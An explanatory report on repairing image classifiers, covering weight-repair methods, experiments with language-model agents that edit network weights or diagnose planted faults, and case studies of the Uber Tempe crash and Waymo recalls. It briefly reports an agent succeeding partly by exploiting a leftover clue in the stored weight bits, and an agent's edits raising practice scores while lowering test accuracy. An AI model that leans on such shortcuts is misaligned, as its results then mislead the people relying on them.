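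A larger test used software to alter parts of existing photographs, such as turning wheels into wooden ones. With three examples from one category, rewriting often cut the errors in other categories by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning fixed errors in the category the examples came from, but typically caused more errors than it corrected in the others. Because these figures count only mistakes caused by the software alterations, they may overstate how well rewriting would work on real wooden wheels.

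### Repair with a guarantee

None of the methods described so far guarantees that the network will classify the failing images correctly. Sotoudeh and Thakur obtain a guarantee by separating two effects of each weight. In a network of ReLU units, a weight affects both whether a unit switches on and what it passes on when it does. As a weight gradually changes, the rate at which the output changes can therefore shift abruptly whenever a unit switches on or off, which makes the right change to the weight very hard to calculate.

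The method makes two copies of the network. One keeps its original weights and determines which units are on, while the other supplies the values and is the only one whose weights change. The output changes in direct proportion to any change in one layer's weights, so each requirement becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies all the inequalities, or proves that none exists.

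The paper illustrates what its guarantee covers with a small network that has one input, x. For x between 0 and 1 the network's output is −x, and for x between 1 and 2 it is −x + (x − 1). The repair must produce new outputs at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The smallest repair changes two weights, by 0.6 and about 1.13, which turns the formulas into −1.6x and −1.6x + (2.13x − 1).

| Input | Output before | Required output | Output after |
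|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 to −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.2 to 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | none | 0.07 |

The repair meets both requirements, but it has moved the output at 2, which neither requirement covers, further than either of the others. If a positive output meant "ball", the repair would have changed the label at 2. The method minimises the change in the weights, which usually helps to preserve other answers but does not guarantee it.

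The guarantee can also cover infinitely many images. In one of the paper's examples, a digit recogniser's accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% in fog. The repair can cover every image on the line between a clear digit and its foggy version, and so every intermediate amount of that fog. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* that methods with guarantees often struggle to scale to larger networks.

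### Searching for better weights

Other programs find new weights by trial and error. Even a simple network has tens of thousands of weights, as *NeuRecover* (2022) points out, and searching over all of them would take a lot of computation. Arachne, described in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), first narrows the search to a few weights in the last layer. It rates each weight in that layer by how much a small change in it would affect the error and by how much it contributes to the output for the failing images. It keeps the weights that no other weight beats on both ratings, typically about five.

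It then tries 100 sets of new values for these weights. In each round, every set moves towards its own best values so far and the best values from any set. A set scores well if it corrects the failing images and preserves the answers on 200 images the network already gets right.

In one experiment, the researchers stopped a network's training early and used Arachne on its most frequent error, labelling cats as dogs. This error became 27.5% less common on the training images and 21.3% less common on new ones. However, the network mislabelled more dogs, while its accuracy on other animals and objects changed little.

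When the error was labelling birds as deer, retraining on the same few images corrected 75% of the chosen failures on average, against 44% for Arachne. But it also broke about 1% of the 200 correct answers, while Arachne broke almost none. If a repair counts as a success only when it corrects at least one failure and breaks nothing in that set of 200, Arachne succeeded in 80% of its runs and retraining in 20%. Retraining nevertheless raised the network's overall accuracy, so the better method depends on whether the engineer cares more about overall accuracy or about particular answers.

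### Sixteen methods on the same tests

Researchers had usually tested their own methods on different networks, and some had used test images during the repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods under the same conditions. The five networks ranged from an 8-layer one that reads handwritten digits to a 249-layer one trained on ImageNet. The study used separate images for repair, for choosing the best version and for the final test, and ran every method three times.

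Six of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, two target a layer or part of the structure, and eight, including Arachne, adjust selected units or weights. The table gives the averages. Repair rate is the share of the network's errors on new test images that the method corrected.

| What the method changes | Relative change in accuracy | Repair rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
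| Whole network (6 methods) | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| One layer or part (2 methods) | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Selected units or weights (8 methods) | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

These averages overstate how usable the methods were, because they leave out the cases in which a method could not run or cut accuracy by more than 10%. Only eight of the 16 methods worked on all five networks. Methods corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, and ten of those involved the whole network.

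The methods that corrected the most errors usually also broke the most correct answers. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections will be easier, was applied to a network that misclassified about 3,450 of 10,000 test images. It corrected 36% of those errors, or about 1,250 images, but nearly as many others changed from right to wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. Another method, GenMuNN, broke no correct answers on four of the networks but also corrected no errors on them.

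Repairs had less predictable effects on robustness. You et al. measured only resistance to attack, meaning small changes that an adversary calculates to cause an error, so their results don't show how the repairs affected recognition in new poses or lighting. Apricot trains many versions of the network on different parts of the training data and moves the weights towards those of the versions that answer correctly. It made attacks on the digit reader 70% less successful. HUDD groups the heat maps of failing images and retrains the network on similar pictures. It improved accuracy on several networks but made attacks 4% to 9% more successful on the four smaller ones. The researchers suspect that HUDD fits too closely to a limited number of failures.

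The fairness tests compared how the networks treated faces of different races, and how they treated colour and greyscale pictures. Most repairs had little effect. The largest changes were on faces, where one method narrowed the gap between groups by 34% and another widened it by 44%, though the gap was small to begin with.

Repair methods did worse on larger networks. Apricot corrected over 70% of the digit reader's errors but under 3% on an 18-layer object-recognition network, and it ruined the ImageNet network. Arachne corrected 0.34% of the ImageNet network's errors. Fine-tuning and retraining on selected or altered images lost less of their effectiveness. The larger networks' harder tasks could also explain the worse results, because telling 1,000 categories apart leaves more ways for a repair to go wrong. Even the largest network in the study is small by current standards.

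The methods also varied widely in running time. On one ten-category network, Apricot took 227 hours, fine-tuning on modified images took 13 minutes, and a method that changes part of the network took 49 seconds.

No method was among the best on every measure. You et al. therefore tried running the old and repaired networks together and combining their answers, for example by averaging their confidence in each label. In the case they describe in detail, this reduced the flips and the effects on fairness and robustness while keeping accuracy fairly high. However, it requires running two networks and does not address the causes of the side effects.

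### Language-model agents as editors

General-purpose language models can now make such edits on request. Ropinski and Kranz had five of these models edit image classifiers in more than 2,600 scored runs. Some requests were to move a concept, such as a bird species, to a different label. Others were to stop the classifier from confusing two categories or to correct its errors on a subgroup, such as sketches of one kind of object.

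An agent received five or eight support images with the labels they should have after the edit, and 64 reference images whose labels should stay the same. It could see how the network responded to the images, but not the images themselves. It could run the network up to 20 times, read weights up to 30 times and make up to eight edits, but it could not train the network. A typical run by either of the two main agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, took about three minutes.

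Both almost always changed the last layer. Opus's edits closely resembled what mathematicians call a rank-one change, which adds multiples of a single pattern to the rows of a table of numbers:

W′ = W + β(eₜ − e_y)dᵀ.

W is the table of last-layer weights, with one row for each label. The pattern d picks out the features that are stronger in the support images than in the reference images. The symbols eₜ and e_y select the rows for the desired label t and the current label y, and β sets the size of the edit. The formula adds βd to the row for t and subtracts it from the row for y. For an image with features f, this raises the score for t by β(d·f), lowers the score for y by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged.

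Suppose a network labels foxes as dogs, and d picks out a single feature that responds to pointed ears. On the fox pictures, this feature averages 2, and "dog" beats "fox" by 3 points. With β = 1, the edit adds 2 points to "fox" and subtracts 2 from "dog", so "fox" wins by 1. But the edit also causes the network to mislabel a dog with fairly pointed ears if its feature value is 1.5 and "dog" originally led "fox" by 2 points, because the edit shifts that comparison by 3. The scores for a dog with floppy ears and a feature value of 0 don't change.

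The researchers scored each edit on new images. For the two kinds of correction, success is the share of targeted errors that the edit corrected, and the side effect is the share of other, previously correct answers that it made wrong. For requests to move a concept, any change to another image's label counted as a side effect. The net score is success minus side effect.

They also tested whether training can prepare a network for later edits. At each step of edit-ready training, the program makes a temporary rank-one edit and checks whether unseen images of the same concept move to the new label and whether other images keep theirs. It adjusts all the network's weights to improve both results, then discards the edit. An older method, Editable Training, from the study of 16 methods, makes its practice edits with small retraining steps instead. The table gives net scores for ordinary training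 and both of these methods.

| Task | Agent | Ordinary | Editable Training | Edit-ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a confusion (30 categories) | Astra | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| | Opus | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Relabel a bird species (vision transformer) | Astra | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| | Opus | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Correct sketches (vision transformer) | Astra | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| | Opus | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
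| Average of nine settings | Astra | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| | Opus | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Preparation helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit and made little difference where they were already easy to edit. Edit-ready training had the highest average for both agents, but its small lead over the older method could be due to chance. Most comparisons used about eight edits each. Two of the three weaker agents did much worse, and neither kind of preparation reliably helped them.

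The net score can also make an edit look better than it is, because the targeted errors are usually few and the other images many. On the confusion task, edit-ready training raised Opus's success from 45% to 77%, but the side effect also rose, from 1.4% to 3.2%. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 test images show the confusion and the network gets 9,000 others right. Correcting 77% of the 50 gains about 39 answers, while spoiling 3.2% of the 9,000 loses 288. In the experiment itself, the edits lowered overall accuracy by 2.4 points on the edit-ready network and by 1.0 on the ordinary one. Across all the tasks and training methods, Astra's and Opus's edits cost 3 to 4 points of accuracy on average. (On the relabelling tasks, a little of this loss is intended, because the original labels count the moved concept as an error.)

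The first edit caused most of both the harm and the benefit. Opus's first edit typically lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and its later edits recovered much of that loss. An agent that checks its work therefore does better than a single calculated change, but 64 reference images are too few to detect everything an edit disturbs.

### Small edits in code and in weights

None of these experiments involved editing a rule-based recogniser, so a comparison has to rest on how the two kinds of program work. Lowering the orange-ball detector's minimum brightness from 100 to 60 changes only one number, but it affects every picture that contains an orange or brown surface in that brightness range, which is why the ball merged with the bench. In both code and weights, a change in one place can alter the answers for many images.

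The programmer knows beforehand that the new threshold cannot affect a picture unless it contains a pixel with the right hue and saturation and a brightness from 60 to 99. Similarly, the rank-one edit leaves all of an image's scores unchanged if d·f is zero. But d is a mixture of features that often have no clear meaning, so the engineer has to run the network to find out which images meet this condition.

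Separating parts also works better in hand-written code than in a trained network. The Schema System gave each object's rules a private store, which limited interference between interpretations. In a network, the labels share features and compete for the highest score, so an edit that improves recognition of foxes can worsen recognition of dogs even if it doesn't change the dog label's row of weights.

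An engineer can keep a repair local by restricting the inputs to which it applies, as a contingency does in a rule-based program. REASSURE, one of the 16 methods, similarly gives a network a small patch that acts only on inputs close to a failing image. The method could run on only two of the five networks. Because the patch leaves all other images alone, it also cannot correct the next similar failure. Santurkar and colleagues' edit for snowy roads changed how the network treats snow everywhere, so it helped with vehicles that were not in its example but could also spoil three other pictures with snow in them.

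## Experiments on finding and undoing an unknown fault after deployment

A working network can lose accuracy when a team moves it to a new system, without anyone knowing why. The cause may be a deployment fault, an error made while converting the network's file or connecting it to new software. The fault does not stop the arithmetic, so the network still runs and gives plausible answers. An engineer who asks for a particular edit, by contrast, already knows which answers are wrong and what they should be.

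| Fault | What has changed | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed colour channels | Images arrive as blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue | An orange ball arrives as a blue one |
| Flipped kernels | The conversion program turns each small grid of weights by 180° | A filter for dark-to-light edges responds to light-to-dark ones |
| Reset normalisation statistics | The stored means and variances return to 0 and 1 | Later layers receive values on the wrong scale |
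| Misordered box coordinates | Software reads x, y, width, height as y, x, height, width | A tall pedestrian gets a wide box in the wrong place |
| Shifted labels | Every output moves one place down the list of labels | Each object gets its neighbour's name |

Heat maps and slice discovery help engineers search the images for a cause, but here the cause is in the stored weights or the software around the network.

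### A blind test

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, planted faults in four public networks and gave the networks to an agent, Claude Opus 5.5. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 classify photographs, DeepLabV3 labels every pixel (segmentation), and Faster R-CNN detects objects. Of the 183 runs, 21 used networks with no fault. In the first 42 runs, the agent was told that a fault existed but not what it was. In the rest, it was told that there might be no fault, one or several.

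The agent could read every weight and had 200 to 500 labelled images. It could run the network at most 50 times, on a few hundred images each time. It had no copy of the original network and could not train the faulty one. At the end it had to submit a verdict, a written diagnosis and an edit, which could change only the weights, even if the fault lay in the incoming images.

The researchers scored each edit on separate images:

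recovery = (score after edit − score with fault) / (score without fault − score with fault).

If a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% and an edit raises it to 74%, recovery is 24/30 = 0.8, which is just enough to count as repaired. The measure is unstable for small faults. If a fault lowers accuracy by only two points, half a point of chance variation changes recovery by 0.25.

### Undoing an inverted image

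One planted fault turned every brightness x into 1 − x, as in a photographic negative. The agent could cancel it by editing the start of the network.

Before the first layer, the software converts each brightness to z = (x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and spread of brightness in the training images. Suppose m = 0.4 and s = 0.2. A pixel of brightness 0.9 should give z = 2.5. After inversion it arrives as 0.1 and gives z′ = −1.5. The correct value is always z = −z′ + b, where b = (1 − 2m)/s, or 1 in this example.

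Now suppose a filter multiplies this pixel by a weight of 3, so it should output 7.5. Changing the weight to −3 gives −3 × −1.5 = 4.5, which is 3 too low. The next layer subtracts a stored mean μ, so lowering μ by 3 makes up the difference. For a whole filter with weights W, the repair is

W → −W and μ → μ − (sum of all W × b).

This works for every brightness, but in a convolutional network it is slightly wrong at the image's border, because the network pads the image with zeros that were never inverted.

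### What the agent found

The agent repaired 123 of the 162 faulted networks and edited none of the 21 sound ones. In the table, a miss means the agent found no fault.

| Test | Repaired | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, fault known to exist | 41 of 42 | 1 |
| Classifiers, existence of a fault unknown | 14 of 24 | 4 |
| Vision transformer, with and without extra reference data | 12 of 24 | 4 |
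| Segmentation, first round | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Segmentation, harder faults | 11 of 18 | 0 |
| Detector | 7 of 15 | 3 |
| Segmentation, unpublished weights | 8 of 9 | 0 |
| Segmentation, five new types of fault | 15 of 15 | 0 |

The overall rate of 76% depends on this mix of tests, because the researchers designed some rounds to be hard and 12 of the faulted transformers appear three times. The absence of false alarms in the 21 runs on sound networks is encouraging, but even if those runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 13%.

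The agent usually located a fault by comparing the network's internal values with those recorded during training. Many convolutional networks store the mean and variance that each filter's output had during training. If a filter's stored variance is 4 and its variance on the new images is 1, the deviation is |ln(1/4)|, or about 1.4. A healthy filter has a deviation near 0. A fault disturbs every layer after it, so the agent looked for the first layer whose filters deviated.

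The agent sometimes found other evidence. In one fault, the researchers added 6 to the detector's score for "background", which made it overlook objects. Training adjusts each label's offset in proportion to the predicted probability minus the correct one. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the adjustments cancel and the sum of the offsets should stay at about zero, where it started. The agent found that the offsets added up to 6.03, with all of the excess in the background offset, and subtracted that amount.

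The agent's repair succeeded in 115 of the 124 runs where it correctly identified the fault's type and location, and in none of the 13 where it misdiagnosed the fault. No edit lowered a score by more than 0.03 points. Ordinary remedies were riskier, since fine-tuning a classifier that had no fault on the labelled images lowered its accuracy by 1.9 to 13 points.

### A script written afterwards

To test whether the job needs an agent, Li and colleagues wrote a script after seeing the faults and the agent's solutions. The script uses the stored statistics to pick out suspicious layers and tries a fixed list of repairs, such as reordering the colour channels or flipping the kernels. It keeps a repair that raises the score by at least one point on both halves of the labelled images, then looks for another fault, up to three times.

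Of the same 48 faulted segmentation networks and detectors, the script repaired 30 and the agent repaired 33. Neither edited a sound network. In one detector with six flipped layers, the agent used 36 runs without locating the fault, while the script repaired the detector by trying a flip of every kernel in that part of the network.

The researchers then planted five types of fault that were not on the script's list:

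- a layer's weights with their signs reversed;
- kernels shifted by one position;
- a layer's input channels in reverse order;
- pairs of labels exchanged;
- two sets of normalisation settings exchanged.

The agent repaired all 15 networks, typically after running each one four times. It recognised the reversed signs, for example, because the measured means were the negatives of the stored ones while the variances matched. The script repaired four networks, in each case because a repair meant for something else happened to compensate for the fault.

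Like a list of hand-written contingencies, the script handles only the cases someone prepared for. It fails on shifted kernels for the same reason that the orange-ball detector fails in half-shadow. In both cases the programmer can add the missing entry once someone has identified the problem. Five more entries would have let the script repair all five new fault types, which Li and colleagues chose knowing that the script lacked them. The 15-to-4 result therefore shows the value of not needing a list, rather than a limit on what scripts can do. An engineer could use an agent to diagnose a new fault once, then add the fix to a script that runs in seconds.

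If the original network is still available, neither may be necessary. Comparing its weights and outputs with those of the deployed copy reveals most conversion errors directly. The experiment did not allow this comparison, and its faults were cleaner than many real ones.

### Where the agent failed

All 12 misses occurred in networks without a reliable record of their normal internal values. Nine were in the vision transformer, which stores no such statistics. The other three were in the detector, whose stored statistics do not match its behaviour even when it has no fault. Replacing them with statistics from the new images cut the fault-free detector's average precision from 0.38 to about 0.12.

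Without a reliable record, the agent has to detect the fault from accuracy alone. Four of the missed faults lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.6 points. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 500 images is about 2 points, so a drop that small is hard to tell from chance. When the researchers supplied internal statistics from the undamaged transformer, the agent missed none of 12 faults and repaired eight. Without those statistics, it missed four and repaired four. Three scripts given the same statistics repaired none, because they adjusted the internal values back toward normal without identifying what had changed them.

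The agent did not always need the stored record. In one test, the researchers flipped the kernels in six layers of the segmentation network and recalculated the statistics to match the damaged network. They expected the agent to succeed in at most one of three attempts, but it succeeded in all three after finding that the pattern of large and small weights in these kernels was the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. It needed 47 or 48 of its 50 runs each time.

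A large fault can also hide a small one. Some networks had both a layer with shuffled channels and a single layer with flipped kernels. The agent found both faults in two of three ResNet-50 runs, but it never found the flipped kernels in nine runs on the transformer or three on the segmentation network. After dealing with the first fault, it tended to attribute the remaining loss to chance or unusual images. The recovery score can be high even when a fault remains. In another pair of faults, undoing the image inversion alone gave a recovery of 0.92 or more, which counts as a repair.

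In other cases the agent knew what was wrong but could not calculate the original weights. Flipping a flipped kernel again restores it exactly, but shuffled channels are harder to restore. 256 channels have about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders, and the agent has to infer the right one by matching each channel to the layer before. Sometimes it succeeded completely, and at other times it switched off the damaged part, which in two segmentation runs gave a recovery of less than 0.3. Reset statistics in the detector were harder still to restore, because the originals came from training images that the agent did not have. It estimated them from the new images and reached a recovery of only 0.59 to 0.72.

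### Damage from training on wrong labels

Most of the faults Li and colleagues studied rearranged the weights without destroying the information in them. Further training on wrong labels does more lasting damage. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) included this kind of fault in WEBench, a set of 210 tasks that involve building, changing or analysing small networks. The main agent tested, GPT-6 Astra, could run a network up to 50 times but could not train it. The table gives the agent's results on repairs.

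| Repair | What determines the right answer | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore overwritten units | the weights alone | 34 of 34 |
| Silence a feature under stated conditions | the weights alone | 25 of 25 |
| Undo wrong labels in two groups of breeds | unseen photographs | 13 of 36 |
| Undo wrong labels in three groups of breeds | unseen photographs | 12 of 43 |

The agent passed all 59 repairs in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 25 of the 79 graded on photographs it had not seen.

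The overwritten units were recoverable because each network had a known symmetry. Suppose a network has six units, and its output must stay the same when its three inputs are reordered in any way. Five units have the weights 3, 1 and 0, each in a different order, and the sixth has 7, 2 and 5. The sixth must be the damaged one, and its original weights were 3, 1 and 0 in the missing order.

In the wrong-label tasks, the networks classified 12 breeds of cat and dog. In each group of four similar breeds, the researchers labelled photographs of three breeds as the fourth, then trained the last two layers on these mislabelled photographs. They told the agent which labels they had changed and how they had trained the network, so it did not have to diagnose the fault. It had to estimate how far the training had moved the weights without seeing any of the photographs.

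With two groups of breeds, the method repaired five of ten networks after half a round of wrong training, but only one of ten after eight rounds. Its corrections mainly removed a uniform shift in the weights for each label, which accounted for most of the early damage. They were usually too small to undo the later damage, which had spread to hidden units. After eight rounds, the repaired networks were still about 30 points less accurate than healthy ones on the breeds that had lost their names.

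The agent had no photographs to test on and never ran a repaired network before submitting it, but better repairs were possible. The researchers took three programs that the agent had written for successful repairs and ran them on all the networks. After four rounds of damage, at least one of the three repaired eight of the ten networks, while the agent itself had repaired one. In a smaller comparison of eight models, only a newer version of the agent, Astra 6.2, solved the wrong-label repairs, so some of the difficulty was specific to the older agent.

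These results do not isolate the effect of wrong labels. The 59 successes were on networks the researchers wrote by program, while the failures were on trained networks. Li and colleagues' agent also had labelled images to test its edits on.

Judging someone else's repair was even harder. In another task, the agent had to decide which of ten proposed repairs brought a damaged classifier to within 8 points of the healthy one. It could not run the repaired networks or see photographs, and it got all ten right in only 2 of 27 scored cases. When the proposals were closest to the 8-point limit, 54% of its verdicts were right, compared with 58% for rejecting every proposal.

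### Repairing vision-language models

An agent can also succeed by using a clue that a real fault would not leave. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) planted a combination of faults in two small vision-language models that answer questions about where objects are. The faults multiplied some rows of weights by unknown factors, reversed the signs of others, and added random noise to a few scattered weights.

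Both models use 16-bit weights, but the experiment's files store them in 32 bits, so the extra 16 bits of every original weight are zero. Multiplying a weight fills those bits, which shows that it has changed. In decimal terms, if every original weight has two decimal places, multiplying 0.25 by 1.37 gives 0.3425, which has four. The extra digits also help to identify the factor, because dividing by 1.37 returns the whole row to two decimal places.

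GPT-6 Astra found this clue without help. Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights to 16 bits, which removed the clue without changing the models' answers to any test question.

| Model | Accuracy when sound | Repair with extra bits | Repair after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 83.3% | 38.5% → 83.9% | 38.5% → 38.8% |
| LFM2-VL-450M | 75.0% | 55.5% → 72.5% | 53.8% → 57.5% |

When Aluguvelly marked the damaged weights again by making the smallest possible change to their extra bits, the agent's edits returned to those weights. Much of the agent's success therefore came from this clue. The clue is less likely to explain Li and colleagues' results, because flipping kernels or reversing channels moves the stored numbers without changing their values.

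Exchanged rows or columns leave no such clue, and the agent did not find them unaided in either vision-language model. In contrast, Li and colleagues' agent found reversed channels in all three segmentation networks. Those networks had stored statistics to check against, which may explain the difference, although the agents and time limits also differed. When the first agent was told that columns had been exchanged, it found the right part of SmolVLM and undid 1,531 of 1,536 exchanges.

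A model can regain accuracy without returning to its original weights. On six rounded copies of SmolVLM, ordinary training of the damaged part raised accuracy by 36.5 points, compared with 19.7 for an agent given a hint about what to look for. Training changed about 7 million weights and returned at most one to its original value. It compensated for the fault without identifying it, which may be enough if only accuracy matters.

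In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to improve a small vision-language model's ordinary weaknesses on six tasks. Claude's edits cut the character error rate on English documents by up to 46%, mainly by correcting the output format. On Arabic handwriting, which the small model could barely read, no edit gave it the missing skill.

The agent also made the model worse at visual mathematics by shortening its answers. It did this because about two-thirds of the answers ran into a length limit before they were finished. Accuracy rose on the practice problems, but on a separate test it fell from 24.8% to 19.9% in one run and 17.1% in the other, because the harder problems needed the reasoning that the edits had removed.

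An agent should recognise when an edit cannot work. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested this with five tasks that mixed impossible edits with difficult but possible ones. Three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about the level of guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26.

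## Accidents, recalls and product fixes

In a product, a recogniser is one part of a larger system. A driverless car has perception software that labels nearby objects, prediction software that estimates where each one will go, and planning software that decides whether to brake, steer or carry on. An accident can follow a recognition error, in which the car misses or mislabels something, or a planning error, in which it identifies everything correctly but still does the wrong thing. Engineers need to know which occurred, because retraining the recognition network does not fix a bad planning rule. Some accident reports and recall filings include enough detail to show this.

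### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. The road had street lighting but no crosswalk at that point. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the software's behaviour from data the car recorded.

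The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
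| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the car had already detected it) and a goal based on its label. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

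Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. A single position is not enough to calculate speed or direction, so after most changes the woman appeared to be standing still. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software applied the goal for vehicles and bicycles and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it.

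The correct label might not have been enough either, because the software gave no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. According to Fortune (2019), investigators said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB adds that the software might still have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had labelled her as a pedestrian continuously.

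Uber's car detected the woman early enough to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. That left the software about 3.5 seconds after first detecting the woman to determine that she was crossing. But 2.5 seconds before impact, it still predicted that she would stay in the next lane. It placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer stop in time.

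Two more rules limited the car's braking. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second so that it could check the danger or the operator could take over. Uber added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking system.

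Both the learned perception and the hand-written rules therefore failed. The pedestrian's label kept changing as she moved, and each time it changed, the rules made the system lose information about where she was going. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

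After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the label changed and braked as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber also re-enabled Volvo's emergency braking. These changes reduce the harm from wrong labels, even if labeling does not improve.

### Waymo and school buses

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs driverless robotaxis. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars and can update their software itself, so they do not have to go to a garage.

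In the autumn of 2025, several Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to planning. The cars had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include buses. A software version released on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

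The rule had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. The changed predictions triggered it in a situation where it was wrong, much as new rules in the airport program SPAM disturbed the order in which old ones ran. The update had caused an error in a case the old version handled correctly, which is the driving equivalent of a negative flip.

The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo says validation was successful but gives no test results. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers in this situation.

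The Austin school district in Texas nevertheless reported five more incidents that November. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another, on 12 January 2026, in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", although the lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car drove past. This time a person made the recognition error, so a correction to the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented it.

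In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March.

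Most of the incidents came after the update, which shows that the problem continued but not that the update had no effect. The faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, while the later incidents could have occurred over almost a year. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next twelve, for example, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.25. The real total is not public (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

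Even a full count of violations would not give an error rate without the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus. Claims Journal reports 19 violations by Waymo cars in Austin. The district's buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 a year before, according to School Transportation News. Human drivers account for nearly all of these, but they also far outnumber Waymo cars. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car.

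Austin can count these violations because it put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. In a district without cameras, a car could pass a stopped bus without anyone reporting it.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

A second Waymo fault involved both recognition and planning. The earlier dates in the table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later ones come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

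| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software from 16 to 29 June |
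| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped freeway rides and filed another recall |

Waymo says that the cars in the Phoenix events did not recognise the closure signs. For the events near San Francisco, it says that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause does not require a recognition error, since a car might identify every cone correctly and still drive through them to avoid a slow lorry.

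The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones and raised their priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which gives some protection even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo began to resume freeway rides on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June, six weeks after the events near San Francisco.

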